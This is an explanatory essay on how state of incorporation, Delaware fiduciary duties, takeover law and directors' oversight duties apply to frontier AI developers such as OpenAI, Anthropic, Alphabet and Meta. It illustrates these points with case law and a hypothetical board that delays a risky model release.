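# Corporate domicile and charter law as levers over frontier AI developers

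## How the place of incorporation determines a company's internal law

Every company exists under the law of one state or country, which lawyers call its state of incorporation or domicile. In the United States, the founders choose this state, and they may pick one where the company has no staff or customers. That state's law governs how the company runs itself: who chooses the directors, what duties the directors owe and to whom, what rights come with a share, and how the company may change its purpose. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several of them are incorporated in Delaware, which gives a small East Coast state some power over businesses whose products people use worldwide.

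It is unclear how much that power matters. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides from a July conference in Hamburg, argues that corporations make the most consequential choices about AI (what to train, how long to test, when to release) internally, so the law that assigns authority inside a corporation is already a kind of AI law. The slides also acknowledge that this law mostly determines who decides and gives little guidance on what they should decide.

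### What a charter creates

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets anyone, wherever they live, form a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state's Division of Corporations. From the date of that filing, the corporation exists as a legal person separate from its owners and can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, the corporation has no end date and its stockholders are not personally liable for its debts.

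The certificate is the company's charter. (The "OpenAI Charter" is a separate, published statement of principles.) A charter must give the company's name, an address and an agent in Delaware, its purpose, and the classes of stock it can issue. The purpose can cover any lawful activity, but founders can expressly limit it. They can also require larger majorities than usual for particular decisions. They can make many of the charter's terms depend on outside events, including a determination by any person or body, so long as the charter spells out how the event changes the term. Read literally, this rule would let a developer tie the voting power of a class of shares to the finding of an outside safety panel.

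Bylaws cover more routine matters than the charter, such as meetings, officers and the size of the board, and may not conflict with the charter or state law. Once a company has sold stock, its stockholders can amend the bylaws. The charter can give directors the same power, but the stockholders keep theirs. Changing the charter ordinarily requires both a board resolution and a stockholder vote, so founders who want a commitment to last put it in the charter.

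### Who chooses, removes and sues directors

Section 141 of the *General Corporation Law* puts the business and affairs of a corporation under the direction of its board, unless the charter assigns some of that power elsewhere. Stockholders elect the board, and by default the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders can remove them only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

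A charter can depart substantially from this. It can give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and it can give some directors more votes than others. If a class elects a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust get their power over directors from special shares of this kind.

In most startups the same tools serve investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain, in which venture capital firms invest money in return for preferred shares and board seats. In one Delaware case it cites, a single venture firm came to hold more than 65 percent of a startup's stock and controlled its board. Investors in that position can hire and fire the management. The law of the chartering state thus enforces whatever allocation of votes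 the charter contains, whether that allocation favors investors or a mission.

Directors do not have a free hand once elected. They owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who manages what belongs to others. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide, sets out two:

- The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of what is material to a decision and to look critically at what management tells them. Courts find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent.
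- The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and to keep their own interests out of it. A director who has the company break the law because crime pays better is also disloyal.

A charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. It cannot excuse disloyalty.

The business judgment rule protects most board decisions. Under this presumption, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if a majority of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted in good faith and with due care. If most of the board had a conflict, the presumption may not apply, and the directors may have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the company.

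A chartering state can rewrite these rules for all its corporations at once. Delaware did so in 2025 with S.B. 21, which amended Section 144 of the Delaware Code. In most major deals with a controlling stockholder, approval by a committee of disinterested directors or by a vote of disinterested stockholders is now enough to block both damages and court orders. Delaware's guide still describes close court review of such deals, even where the company used procedural safeguards. A commentary quoted in *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, says the bill aimed to keep Delaware the preferred home for corporations.

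When directors breach their duties and harm the company, the legal claim belongs to the company, but the directors control it and are unlikely to sue themselves. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, with any recovery normally going to the company. People outside the company, including users and anyone harmed by a product, ordinarily cannot bring such a suit.

Domicile even determines who counts as a shareholder for this purpose. In *Ezrasons, Inc. v. Rudd* (2025), a New York firm that owned shares in the British bank Barclays sued almost four dozen of the bank's current and former directors and officers in New York. The firm was a beneficial owner, meaning that it had the economic interest in the shares but was not named on the company's register. A New York statute lists beneficial owners among those who may bring such suits, for both domestic and foreign companies,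 but English law allows only registered members to bring them. The New York Court of Appeals applied English law because Barclays is an English company, and the suit failed.

### The internal affairs doctrine

That result follows from the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. The leading definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). The Court reasoned that only one state should regulate these relations because a corporation could otherwise face conflicting demands. For instance, two states might require different majorities for the same merger vote.

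American courts first stated the rule in the 1860s, when the choice of law hardly mattered because most corporations did business only in the state that had chartered them. Railroads made the choice matter more, and late in the century New Jersey began selling charters to any company. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, Delaware took over the business. *Dormancy and Delaware* reports that two million entities now have Delaware charters, including 67 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Only one Fortune 500 company has its headquarters in Delaware.

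Illinois invoked the internal affairs doctrine in *MITE* and lost. An Illinois law let the secretary of state block a tender offer, a public bid to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. The law covered any target that met two of three conditions: a main office in Illinois, an Illinois charter, or at least 10 percent of its capital in Illinois. It could therefore apply to companies incorporated in other states. MITE, a Delaware corporation run from Connecticut, bid for an Illinois company and challenged the law. The Court struck it down as an excessive burden on interstate commerce. Illinois argued that it was only regulating the internal affairs of its own companies, but the Court held that a sale of shares to an outsider is not an internal affair and that Illinois had no interest in the internal affairs of other states' corporations.

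Five years later, in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corporation of America* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a narrower law from Indiana. Under that law, a buyer whose stake in certain Indiana corporations crossed 20, 33⅓ or 50 percent could vote the new shares only if the other, disinterested shareholders agreed. Dynamics Corporation held 9.6 percent of CTS, an Indiana company, and was bidding for enough stock to reach 27.5 percent. The Court upheld the law even though it plainly affected a national market in shares. "No principle of corporation law and practice is more firmly established," Justice Powell wrote, than a state's authority over the corporations it charters. As long as each state regulates voting rights only in its own corporations, only one state's law governs those rights in any given corporation.

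Together, the two cases give a state broad power over the governance of companies it charters, wherever their shareholders live, and very little over companies chartered elsewhere. They do not make the doctrine a constitutional requirement. In *CTS*, the Court wrote that the law of the state of incorporation "traditionally" applies, and *Dormancy and Delaware* interprets that wording as a deliberate refusal to go further.

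A company can operate in California while Delaware law governs its internal affairs. Delaware does not require incorporators to live there, and its code allows a board to meet and keep offices outside the state. The company needs only a registered address and an agent in Delaware. Courts elsewhere then generally apply Delaware law to disputes among the company's insiders. Delaware's courts likewise apply the law of the place of incorporation to companies formed elsewhere, including in foreign countries. In *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a trial judge who had declined to apply Panama's law to the internal affairs of a Panamanian company.

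The doctrine has exceptions. In 2024 New York's highest court decided a case about FanDuel, a betting company with a Scottish charter and a New York headquarters, whose founders accused its directors of undervaluing the company in a merger. The choice of law mattered a great deal because under Scots law directors owe their duties to the company and not to its shareholders. The court applied Scots law, but only as a presumption that a litigant could overcome by showing that the place of incorporation had minimal interest in the matter and that New York's interest was dominant. California has a statute that imposes some of its own rules on out-of-state companies with strong California ties. Kirkland & Ellis, in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2005), reported that Delaware's highest court had refused to defer to that statute,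 without completely settling the matter. Other countries frequently apply their own corporate law to any company headquartered there, according to a text on the teaching site Open Casebook.

### Charter, headquarters and market

The doctrine covers only relations inside the company. *Opportunism and Internal Affairs* (Buccola, 2018) explains that the chartering state governs stockholders, directors and officers, while ordinary territorial law governs the company's dealings with everyone else. Public authorities therefore have three separate grounds for regulating a developer: where it is chartered (for example, Delaware), where it is run (San Francisco) and where it sells (the European Union).

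Delaware law governs how a Delaware corporation elects and removes directors, what fiduciary duties they owe, what powers each class of stock has and how the charter can be amended. If a stockholder believes the board ignored evidence that a model was dangerous, Delaware law determines whether the stockholder can sue on the company's behalf and what the stockholder must prove, even if a judge in San Francisco hears the case.

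A Delaware company with its head office in California is subject to California's rules on the people and property there, especially employment law. These rules can be hard to separate from internal affairs. Delaware law governs an officer's duties to the company, but in 2012 a California appeals court held that a wrongful termination claim went beyond internal governance, so California law could apply.

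The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. It requires them to keep technical documentation and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce systemic risks. It does not govern the election of their directors. The law governing injury claims also tends to depend on where the product is sold or used. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. A company's domicile does not decide such a case, because a user's injury is not an internal affair.

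Federal law imposes disclosure duties on a company that lists its shares in the United States, whichever state chartered it.

A developer can escape each basis for jurisdiction by a different move. It can reincorporate outside Delaware, which replaces Delaware's rules without moving its staff or customers. It can move its management out of California and keep its Delaware charter. To escape the AI Act, it would have to give up its European sales, which would probably be the most expensive of the three moves.

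### Where twelve developers stand

The table describes each company as of late 2026. Its legal forms for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI come from *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, which also lists Alphabet and Microsoft as public companies. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) also describes Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. A dagger marks an entry that rests on earlier public information and remains unconfirmed for late 2026. It applies to every entry in the headquarters column.

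| Developer | State or country of incorporation | Headquarters† | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco | PBC with a nonprofit in control |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | PBC |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent) | Delaware† | Mountain View, California | Ordinary corporation, publicly traded |
| Meta | Delaware† | Menlo Park, California | Ordinary corporation, publicly traded† |
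| Microsoft | Washington State† | Redmond, Washington | Ordinary corporation, publicly traded |
| xAI / SpaceX | xAI: Nevada†; SpaceX: Texas† | xAI: Palo Alto, California; SpaceX: Starbase, Texas | xAI: ordinary corporation, earlier a Nevada PBC, with SpaceX as owner†; SpaceX: ordinary corporation† |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not confirmed | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv | Not confirmed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not confirmed | San Francisco | PBC† |
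| Mistral AI | France† | Paris | Simplified joint-stock company (SAS)† |
| DeepSeek | China† | Hangzhou | Limited liability company† |
| Moonshot AI | Not confirmed | Beijing | Not confirmed |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands† | Hangzhou | Exempted company, publicly traded† |

If these entries still hold, a change to Delaware's corporate code would affect OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. It would not affect Microsoft, a Washington corporation, or xAI, which has no Delaware charter. A company can also be managed far from where it is chartered. Alibaba's executives work in Hangzhou, but Cayman Islands law governs the duties of its parent company's directors. No American state's law governs the internal affairs of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, and states can regulate these companies only through what they do or sell in the United States.

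## Whether directors of an ordinary corporation may put public safety before profit

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI develop AI inside ordinary corporations, whose legal form does not commit them to any public benefit. Their directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders, but not to the people a model might injure. Those duties do not necessarily require directors to release a profitable model whatever the danger to the public.

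Delaware law, which governs Alphabet and Meta, lets a board give up a lot of profit for the sake of safety only if it honestly believes that doing so will make the company worth more in the long run. The board loses that freedom when the directors admit that they are sacrificing stockholder value or when they sell the company for cash.

### Whose interests directors serve

The case that deals most directly with harm to outsiders is *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), in which the stockholder James McRitchie sued Meta's directors, including its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Laster, a vice chancellor (judge) of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, dismissed the suit.

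McRitchie relied on news reports about leaked company documents. According to the reports, Meta's researchers had found that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and a change to Facebook's algorithm had increased engagement while making the site "an angrier place". McRitchie alleged that Meta did not fix such harms because doing so would cost it money. In 2021 the company spent $44 billion buying back its shares, compared with the $5 billion it cited as safety spending. The court assumed all this was true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case early.

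McRitchie argued that directors' duty to "stockholders" must mean a duty to diversified investors, so directors may not enrich the company at the economy's expense. Institutional investors held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most such investors own shares across the whole market, so their returns depend mainly on the economy rather than on any one company. When Meta profits by imposing costs on others (negative externalities), these investors lose money elsewhere in their portfolios. Had he won, the argument would have extended easily to AI, because a fund invested across the whole market has a strong interest in avoiding a catastrophe that damages the whole economy.

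Laster held that directors serve stockholders only as investors in the company those directors oversee. Earlier Delaware decisions had refused to protect stockholders in other roles, such as employee or creditor, and he saw no reason to treat their other investments differently. He also doubted that McRitchie's rule would always help the public. An investor who owns every competitor in an industry could gain if they all cut output and raised prices.

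The ruling means that a stockholder cannot force a board to protect the wider economy at the company's expense, though it does not stop a board from choosing to. McRitchie had claimed that the existing rule barred directors from even considering costs to the economy, which Laster called a caricature. Laster wrote that directors "can and should" consider effects on the economy and society when deciding what is good for the company, because a company that becomes a "pariah" through the harm it does will not create lasting value.

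Directors still may not break the law for profit, and Laster thought Delaware could contribute little more than that prohibition. Legislatures can restrict externalities, and corporate law then requires directors to comply. If Delaware tried to regulate externalities through directors' duties, companies that objected could incorporate elsewhere.

### How much the business judgment rule permits

Delaware courts expect directors to seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders, but when the business judgment rule protects a decision, they ask little more than whether it had some rational business purpose. A board can therefore be wrong about whether safety is profitable and still face no liability.

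Directors have further room because Delaware law treats stockholders' money as a permanent investment in a company with no end date, so a board may accept losses now for gains much later. The link to profit can also be loose. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), one of the cases Laster discusses, a company bought back its retirees' shares for about $162 each just before a sale that would have paid about $700 a share. The buyback left the other stockholders $60 million better off, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors. Laster comments that the business judgment rule would also have protected the directors if they had let the retirees keep their shares, on the theory that employees who saw the company treat retirees well would work harder and stay longer.

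If a board can justify giving up $60 million with a theory about morale, it can justify a good deal of safety testing.

Commentators disagree somewhat about whether the link to profit is needed at all. In Laster's view, other people's interests count only as a means to stockholder value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts that nobody can compel a board to reduce externalities, but argues that Laster's language is too strict. Under its reading, a board may avoid externalities even at some cost to profit, and stockholders, not judges, should object if they dislike the result.

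The post points out that courts tolerate departures from the single-company rule. In *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971), a parent company made its partly owned Venezuelan subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary unable to pursue opportunities elsewhere. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule because every share received the same dividend. The case is decent evidence that courts don't enforce the single-company rule very strictly, but weaker evidence that a board could openly put outsiders ahead of stockholders, since the stockholders in *Sinclair* at least received the cash.

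Most boards will find a plausible connection between safety and the company's future, so in practice the dispute matters only to boards that can't.

### When directors admit to sacrificing profit

The classic statement that companies exist for their stockholders comes from a Michigan case, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), which does not bind Delaware's courts. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company had a huge surplus. He wanted to expand production and cut the price of his cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company and also made their own cars, sued for a dividend. Ford testified in effect that the company had made enough money and that he wanted more people to share the benefits.

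The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million. In a passage that Laster quotes, the court said that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the ...". Directors may choose how to pursue that end, but they may not replace it. The court still let the factory expansion go ahead because judges are not business experts. Ford could have defended his whole policy as a way of selling more cars, but he hurt his case by speaking openly about other motives.

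Delaware's closest equivalent is *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a case about the classified advertising site craigslist. According to the opinion (Chandler, 2010), eBay owned 28.4 percent of craigslist and launched a competing site in 2007. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest, dominated the board, and wanted craigslist to remain a community service. Quimbee's brief of the case adds that they feared their heirs would one day sell to eBay.

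They responded with three measures, which the law firm note Richards, Layton & Finger's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* describes:

- They staggered the directors' terms, which prevented eBay from electing a director on its own.
- They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive for a stockholder to acquire more than a set share of the company.
- They offered new shares to stockholders who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over their existing ones.

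The court upheld the staggered terms and canceled the other two measures. Directors may consider interests other than those of stockholders, but the court said that this "must lead at some point to value for stockholders" (quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision*, 2010). Newmark and Buckmaster had not shown that protecting the site's culture would produce that value.

The ruling's reach is limited. The two men lost over measures aimed at another stockholder, which courts examine more closely than ordinary business decisions. The court did not order craigslist to charge for more of its listings. The case arose only because eBay owned shares and objected. If Newmark and Buckmaster had owned the whole company, there would have been no other stockholder to object.

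Founders who want to put safety first openly can say so in the charter. Laster describes three ways to do this for diversified investors, and the same tools would presumably work for safety. A charter can limit the company's purpose, which lets a court declare acts outside that purpose void. It can restrict the directors' powers. It can also state for whose benefit the directors owe their duties, though Laster says only that such a clause "would seem to" work. The public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests, is a ready-made version of the third approach.

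### When the company is for sale

Directors have much less freedom once they decide to sell the company for cash. In *Unocal* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court said a board facing a hostile bid could consider the effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community, but the court limited that permission months later in *Revlon* (1986).

Pantry Pride, a company that Ron Perelman controlled, offered $47.50 a share for the cosmetics company Revlon. In Laster's account, Revlon's board resisted, partly by swapping 10 million shares for notes, a form of debt. Pantry Pride raised its bid to $53 and then to $56.25. The board instead accepted $57.25 from Forstmann Little, a private equity firm, and agreed to terms that discouraged further bids. In return, Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes, which had fallen.

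The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they decided to sell, they became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". They could not help the noteholders by accepting terms that ended the auction, even though many noteholders were probably also stockholders.

A continuing company can argue that treating creditors well now will help it borrow later. Stockholders who are bought out for cash won't share in that later benefit. By the same logic, they gain nothing as stockholders if the buyer of an AI developer tests its models carefully, which weakens the case for considering safety in a cash sale.

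*Revlon* does not require a board to sell. In *Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let directors keep a poison pill against an offer well above the market price because they believed, in good faith and after a reasonable investigation, that the company was worth more in the long term. A merger paid for in the shares of a widely held company also usually falls outside *Revlon*, because the stockholders keep an interest in the combined business.

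### A board delays a model for a year

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation worth $300 billion has a model ready for release. Management expects the model to earn $2 billion in its first year. The safety team thinks there is a 1 percent chance that someone will use it for a cyberattack so destructive that the resulting claims bankrupt the company. A year of further work would remove the risk, and the board votes to wait.

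On these invented numbers, waiting is good for stockholders because they give up $2 billion to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $300 billion, which is an expected loss of $3 billion.

Now suppose the chance is 0.1 percent. The expected loss to stockholders falls to $300 million, and the delay looks like a bad deal for them. But if the attack would do $10 trillion of damage to the world, the expected harm is still $10 billion, five times the forgone profit. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so outsiders bear nearly all of that harm. McRitchie wanted fiduciary duties to close this gap between the stockholders' loss and the total harm.

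A court would not do this arithmetic. It would look at whether the directors informed themselves and acted honestly, and the board could record several reasons for waiting:

- **Liability.** A Los Angeles jury has already found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* also describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit alleging that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor. The board could say that it wants to avoid creating the same evidence.
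- **Compliance.** Directors may not decide to ignore the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk because a fine would cost less than a delay.
- **The business itself.** A serious accident could drive away customers and researchers and provoke much harsher regulation. It could also end the company.

Directors should also take the warning seriously because they have a duty to monitor the company's central risks. The minutes should show that they read the safety team's evidence, saw the forecast of lost profit and considered alternatives, such as releasing the model to a few customers first. Directors can rely on any of these reasons without proof that the catastrophe would have happened.

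The obvious plaintiff is a stockholder who lost money when the share price fell, but a court would probably dismiss the suit before trial. It would have to be a derivative suit, so the stockholder would first have to ask the board to sue its own members, or show that too few directors could consider the request impartially. If the board had no conflict of interest, the suit would probably fail at this step. If it got further, the business judgment rule would protect the decision. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness.

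Other people could sue over promises, though not over the decision to wait. Customers might have contracts that guarantee access by a certain date. Investors might say that the company misled them about the release. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* cites a case of this kind against Apple, which announced new features for its Siri assistant in June 2024 and delayed them in March 2025. According to the slides, Apple lost about $900 billion in market value. A board that expects to delay models should be careful about announcing release dates.

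If the board had released the model instead, members of the public could not have sued the directors for failing to wait, though people injured by the model might have had claims against the company.

The result is less certain if the directors openly record in the minutes that waiting will leave the company poorer even in the long run, and that they are waiting anyway because humanity matters more than the stockholders. A stockholder could then cite *eBay* and accuse them of disloyalty, which no charter can excuse. A court might well let that claim proceed, but it is hard to predict what it would do next. The court in *Dodge* ordered a dividend, and the court in *eBay* struck down two defensive measures, but neither ordered a company to sell a product.

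### A bidder arrives during the delay

Suppose that during the year of waiting, a rival offers to buy the whole company for cash at 40 percent above the market price. The rival openly plans to release the model at once.

*Airgas* lets directors refuse an offer if they honestly believe that the company will be worth more than the offer once the model is safe. They need evidence, such as a valuation from their bankers. If the bankers value the company below the offer, the directors will struggle to justify refusing, because they defended the delay on the grounds of long-term value, and selling would now bring shareholders more. And if they choose to sell for cash, they can't accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer.

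Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this is roughly what happened to Twitter in 2022. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), he imagines directors who thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. He says they would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing Musk's offer, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth.

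This would be too strong as a general rule, since Delaware does not require boards to accept every high offer. But Gadinis's account relies heavily on the advisers' valuation. Directors who believed it could not honestly have said that the price was too low, so their only ground for refusing would have been their doubts about Musk. Those doubts had no obvious connection to the value of the shares that stockholders were about to give up.

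It isn't clear that Twitter's directors wanted to refuse the sale. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) concludes that the company's leaders chose to disregard its stakeholders when they negotiated it, and infers that corporate statements about mission and purpose are mostly for show. Board Agenda's *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale overstated* (2023) reports that other experts think the paper makes too much of a single deal. That criticism seems fair for companies in general, but a single sale of an AI developer could put a dangerous model in different hands.

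Gadinis says that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation, because directors could then consider more than the price.

A controlling stockholder can also block a takeover by refusing to sell. CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), in which a family that controlled a company proposed to buy out the other stockholders at $25.75 a share. Outsiders offered $27.80, but the family refused to sell, and the court would not order the board to help the outsiders overcome that refusal. Zuckerberg held only 13.6 percent of Meta's equity at the time of McRitchie's suit, but his shares carried a majority of the votes. No bidder could take over Meta without his consent, so a hostile takeover does not threaten its safety policy as long as he supports that policy.

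### Does fiduciary duty force AI companies to race?

Many people say that directors must put profit first. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, writes that a traditional for-profit corporation's single aim is to maximize its stockholders' profits. *AI Governance*, an essay from the venture capital firm Variant, claims that the law will not let an ordinary corporation's directors put a mission ahead of returns, and cites the craigslist case.

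Laster and the *Dodge* court both treat stockholder value as the end that directors must pursue. Laster also quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who was perplexed that people are shocked when profit-seeking companies take dangerous shortcuts. Strine thought such companies will seek profit by every legal means, so society should regulate them. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, a developer that delays a year may permanently lose its market position. A director who thinks the risk falls almost entirely on other people will find little in Delaware law that calls for stopping.

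But a duty to pursue long-term value does not require directors to be first to market. Directors decide whether speed or caution will make the company more valuable, and courts rarely second-guess them. Craigslist's directors lost because they had rejected the goal of stockholder value, and a board that delays a model for the reasons above has not rejected it.

An ordinary corporation can restrict access to its technology as a matter of routine, and some already do. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Alphabet consulted more than 50 outside experts about AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structures of biological molecules. It then offered the model through a controlled server and did not release the weights, the numbers that would let anyone run a copy. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has received more than 900 submissions. But keeping control of a model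 can also be good business, and these examples don't show that either company would accept a very expensive delay.

I would put more weight on pay and markets than on fiduciary duty as causes of a race.

Executives with large grants of stock lose money when a launch is delayed and the share price falls. McRitchie's complaint alleged that Meta based executive pay solely on financial performance, and the company also required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock. Delaware law required neither policy. A board could tie bonuses to safety targets, and the business judgment rule would ordinarily protect that choice too.

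Investors can also punish restraint without going to court, by selling their shares, declining to fund the next data center or voting for different directors. Competition adds to the pressure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks in Ortutay's article whether American developers will reconsider their guardrails as they face Chinese open-source models with fewer limits. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors examine whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Directors of an ordinary corporation could give a safety team this authority by resolution, but they could revoke it at the next board meeting.

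## When failing to monitor AI risk breaches directors' duties

The business judgment rule protects board decisions, but many corporate disasters don't involve one. Staff notice a danger, the directors never hear about it, and the company pays for the damage. Delaware's oversight duty covers these cases by requiring directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks and its compliance with the law. Stockholders can bring a derivative suit if directors don't make that effort.

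Suits claiming that directors failed to monitor risk usually fail, because the plaintiff has to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. The duty to monitor requires an AI developer's board to have some way of hearing about dangerous models and to respond in good faith to what it hears, but the board can largely choose how to respond.

### Two ways to breach the duty

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch employees breaking the law. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, read that ruling narrowly. Caremark, a health care company, had paid consulting fees and research grants to doctors, some of whom prescribed its services to patients. Federal law prohibits paying for referrals of patients on Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance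 programs. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total, and stockholders wanted its directors to cover the loss.

Allen, the head of the Court of Chancery, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for bringing problems to their attention. He left the system's level of detail to their business judgment. But he considered the suit "extremely weak". Experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful, and the company had internal audits and an ethics hotline. He approved a settlement that required a new compliance committee but no payment from the directors.

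Ten years later Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, adopted Allen's test for the Delaware Supreme Court. Directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Holland treated this knowing failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it.

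*Stone* shows how demanding the test is. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Two men had used accounts at one branch to defraud more than forty investors. A federal regulator concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering program "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The court still dismissed the suit. AmSouth had a compliance department of nineteen professionals, an officer who briefed the board every year, and a board committee that oversaw the program quarterly. The directors had tried to monitor the bank, and Holland refused to infer bad faith from the system's failure.

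As in any derivative suit, plaintiffs must also get past the board's right to decide whether the company sues. In an oversight case, they usually have to allege specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must do this before they can demand evidence through the lawsuit. Allen called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and judges have quoted him ever since.

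### Risks that are central to the business

Plaintiffs won an important appeal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts that a listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Management had received test reports of listeria in some plants, but the minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them, according to Skadden (2019).

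Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for the company and let the suit proceed. Directors have wide discretion over how to monitor such a risk, but they have to try. The parties later settled for a reported $60 million. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty applies to private companies too.

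Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied the same reasoning to the 737 MAX. Software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. According to the stockholders, whose account the court accepted at that stage, none of the board's five committees was responsible for airplane safety, and the board set aside no regular time for it until after the second crash. Management wrote to the directors about safety when it chose to, and told them that the plane was safe.

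Two of Boeing's defenses would matter to an AI developer. Boeing said that its Audit Committee handled risk, but Zurn found that the committee mainly looked at financial risk. Boeing also said that the board had followed the plane's progress toward federal certification. Zurn replied that meeting a regulator's requirements does not show that directors were monitoring safety themselves, and that this board had followed certification mostly to track production and revenue. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's board would need to do more than learn that a model had passed its tests and would launch on time.

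The stockholders also had a claim based on ignored warnings. After the first crash, the directors held a call with optional attendance. In February 2019, the month before the second plane crashed, they formally decided to delay any investigation of their own.

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) reports that a lead plaintiff called it Delaware's largest oversight settlement. The company also agreed to adopt new safety and oversight protocols.

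### Officers who see the warnings first

At an AI developer, the head of security or research will probably learn about a dangerous model long before the board does. Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers also owe a duty of oversight, generally limited to their own areas of responsibility. They must gather information and either deal with red flags or report them upward. An officer with credible evidence that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it just because it concerns another department. As with directors, the plaintiff must prove bad faith.

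The officer in that case was David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources. Stockholders alleged that he had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and had harassed employees himself. The warnings included two rounds of coordinated complaints to a federal agency and a walkout in thirty cities.

About five weeks after letting the claim against Fairhurst proceed, Laster dismissed the whole case. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains why. Once the directors knew about the harassment, the company hired consultants, rewrote its policies and set up a hotline, and the board fired Fairhurst. Harassment continued, but the directors only had to make a good-faith effort to stop it. Because they faced no serious risk of liability, they could decide for themselves whether the company should sue Fairhurst.

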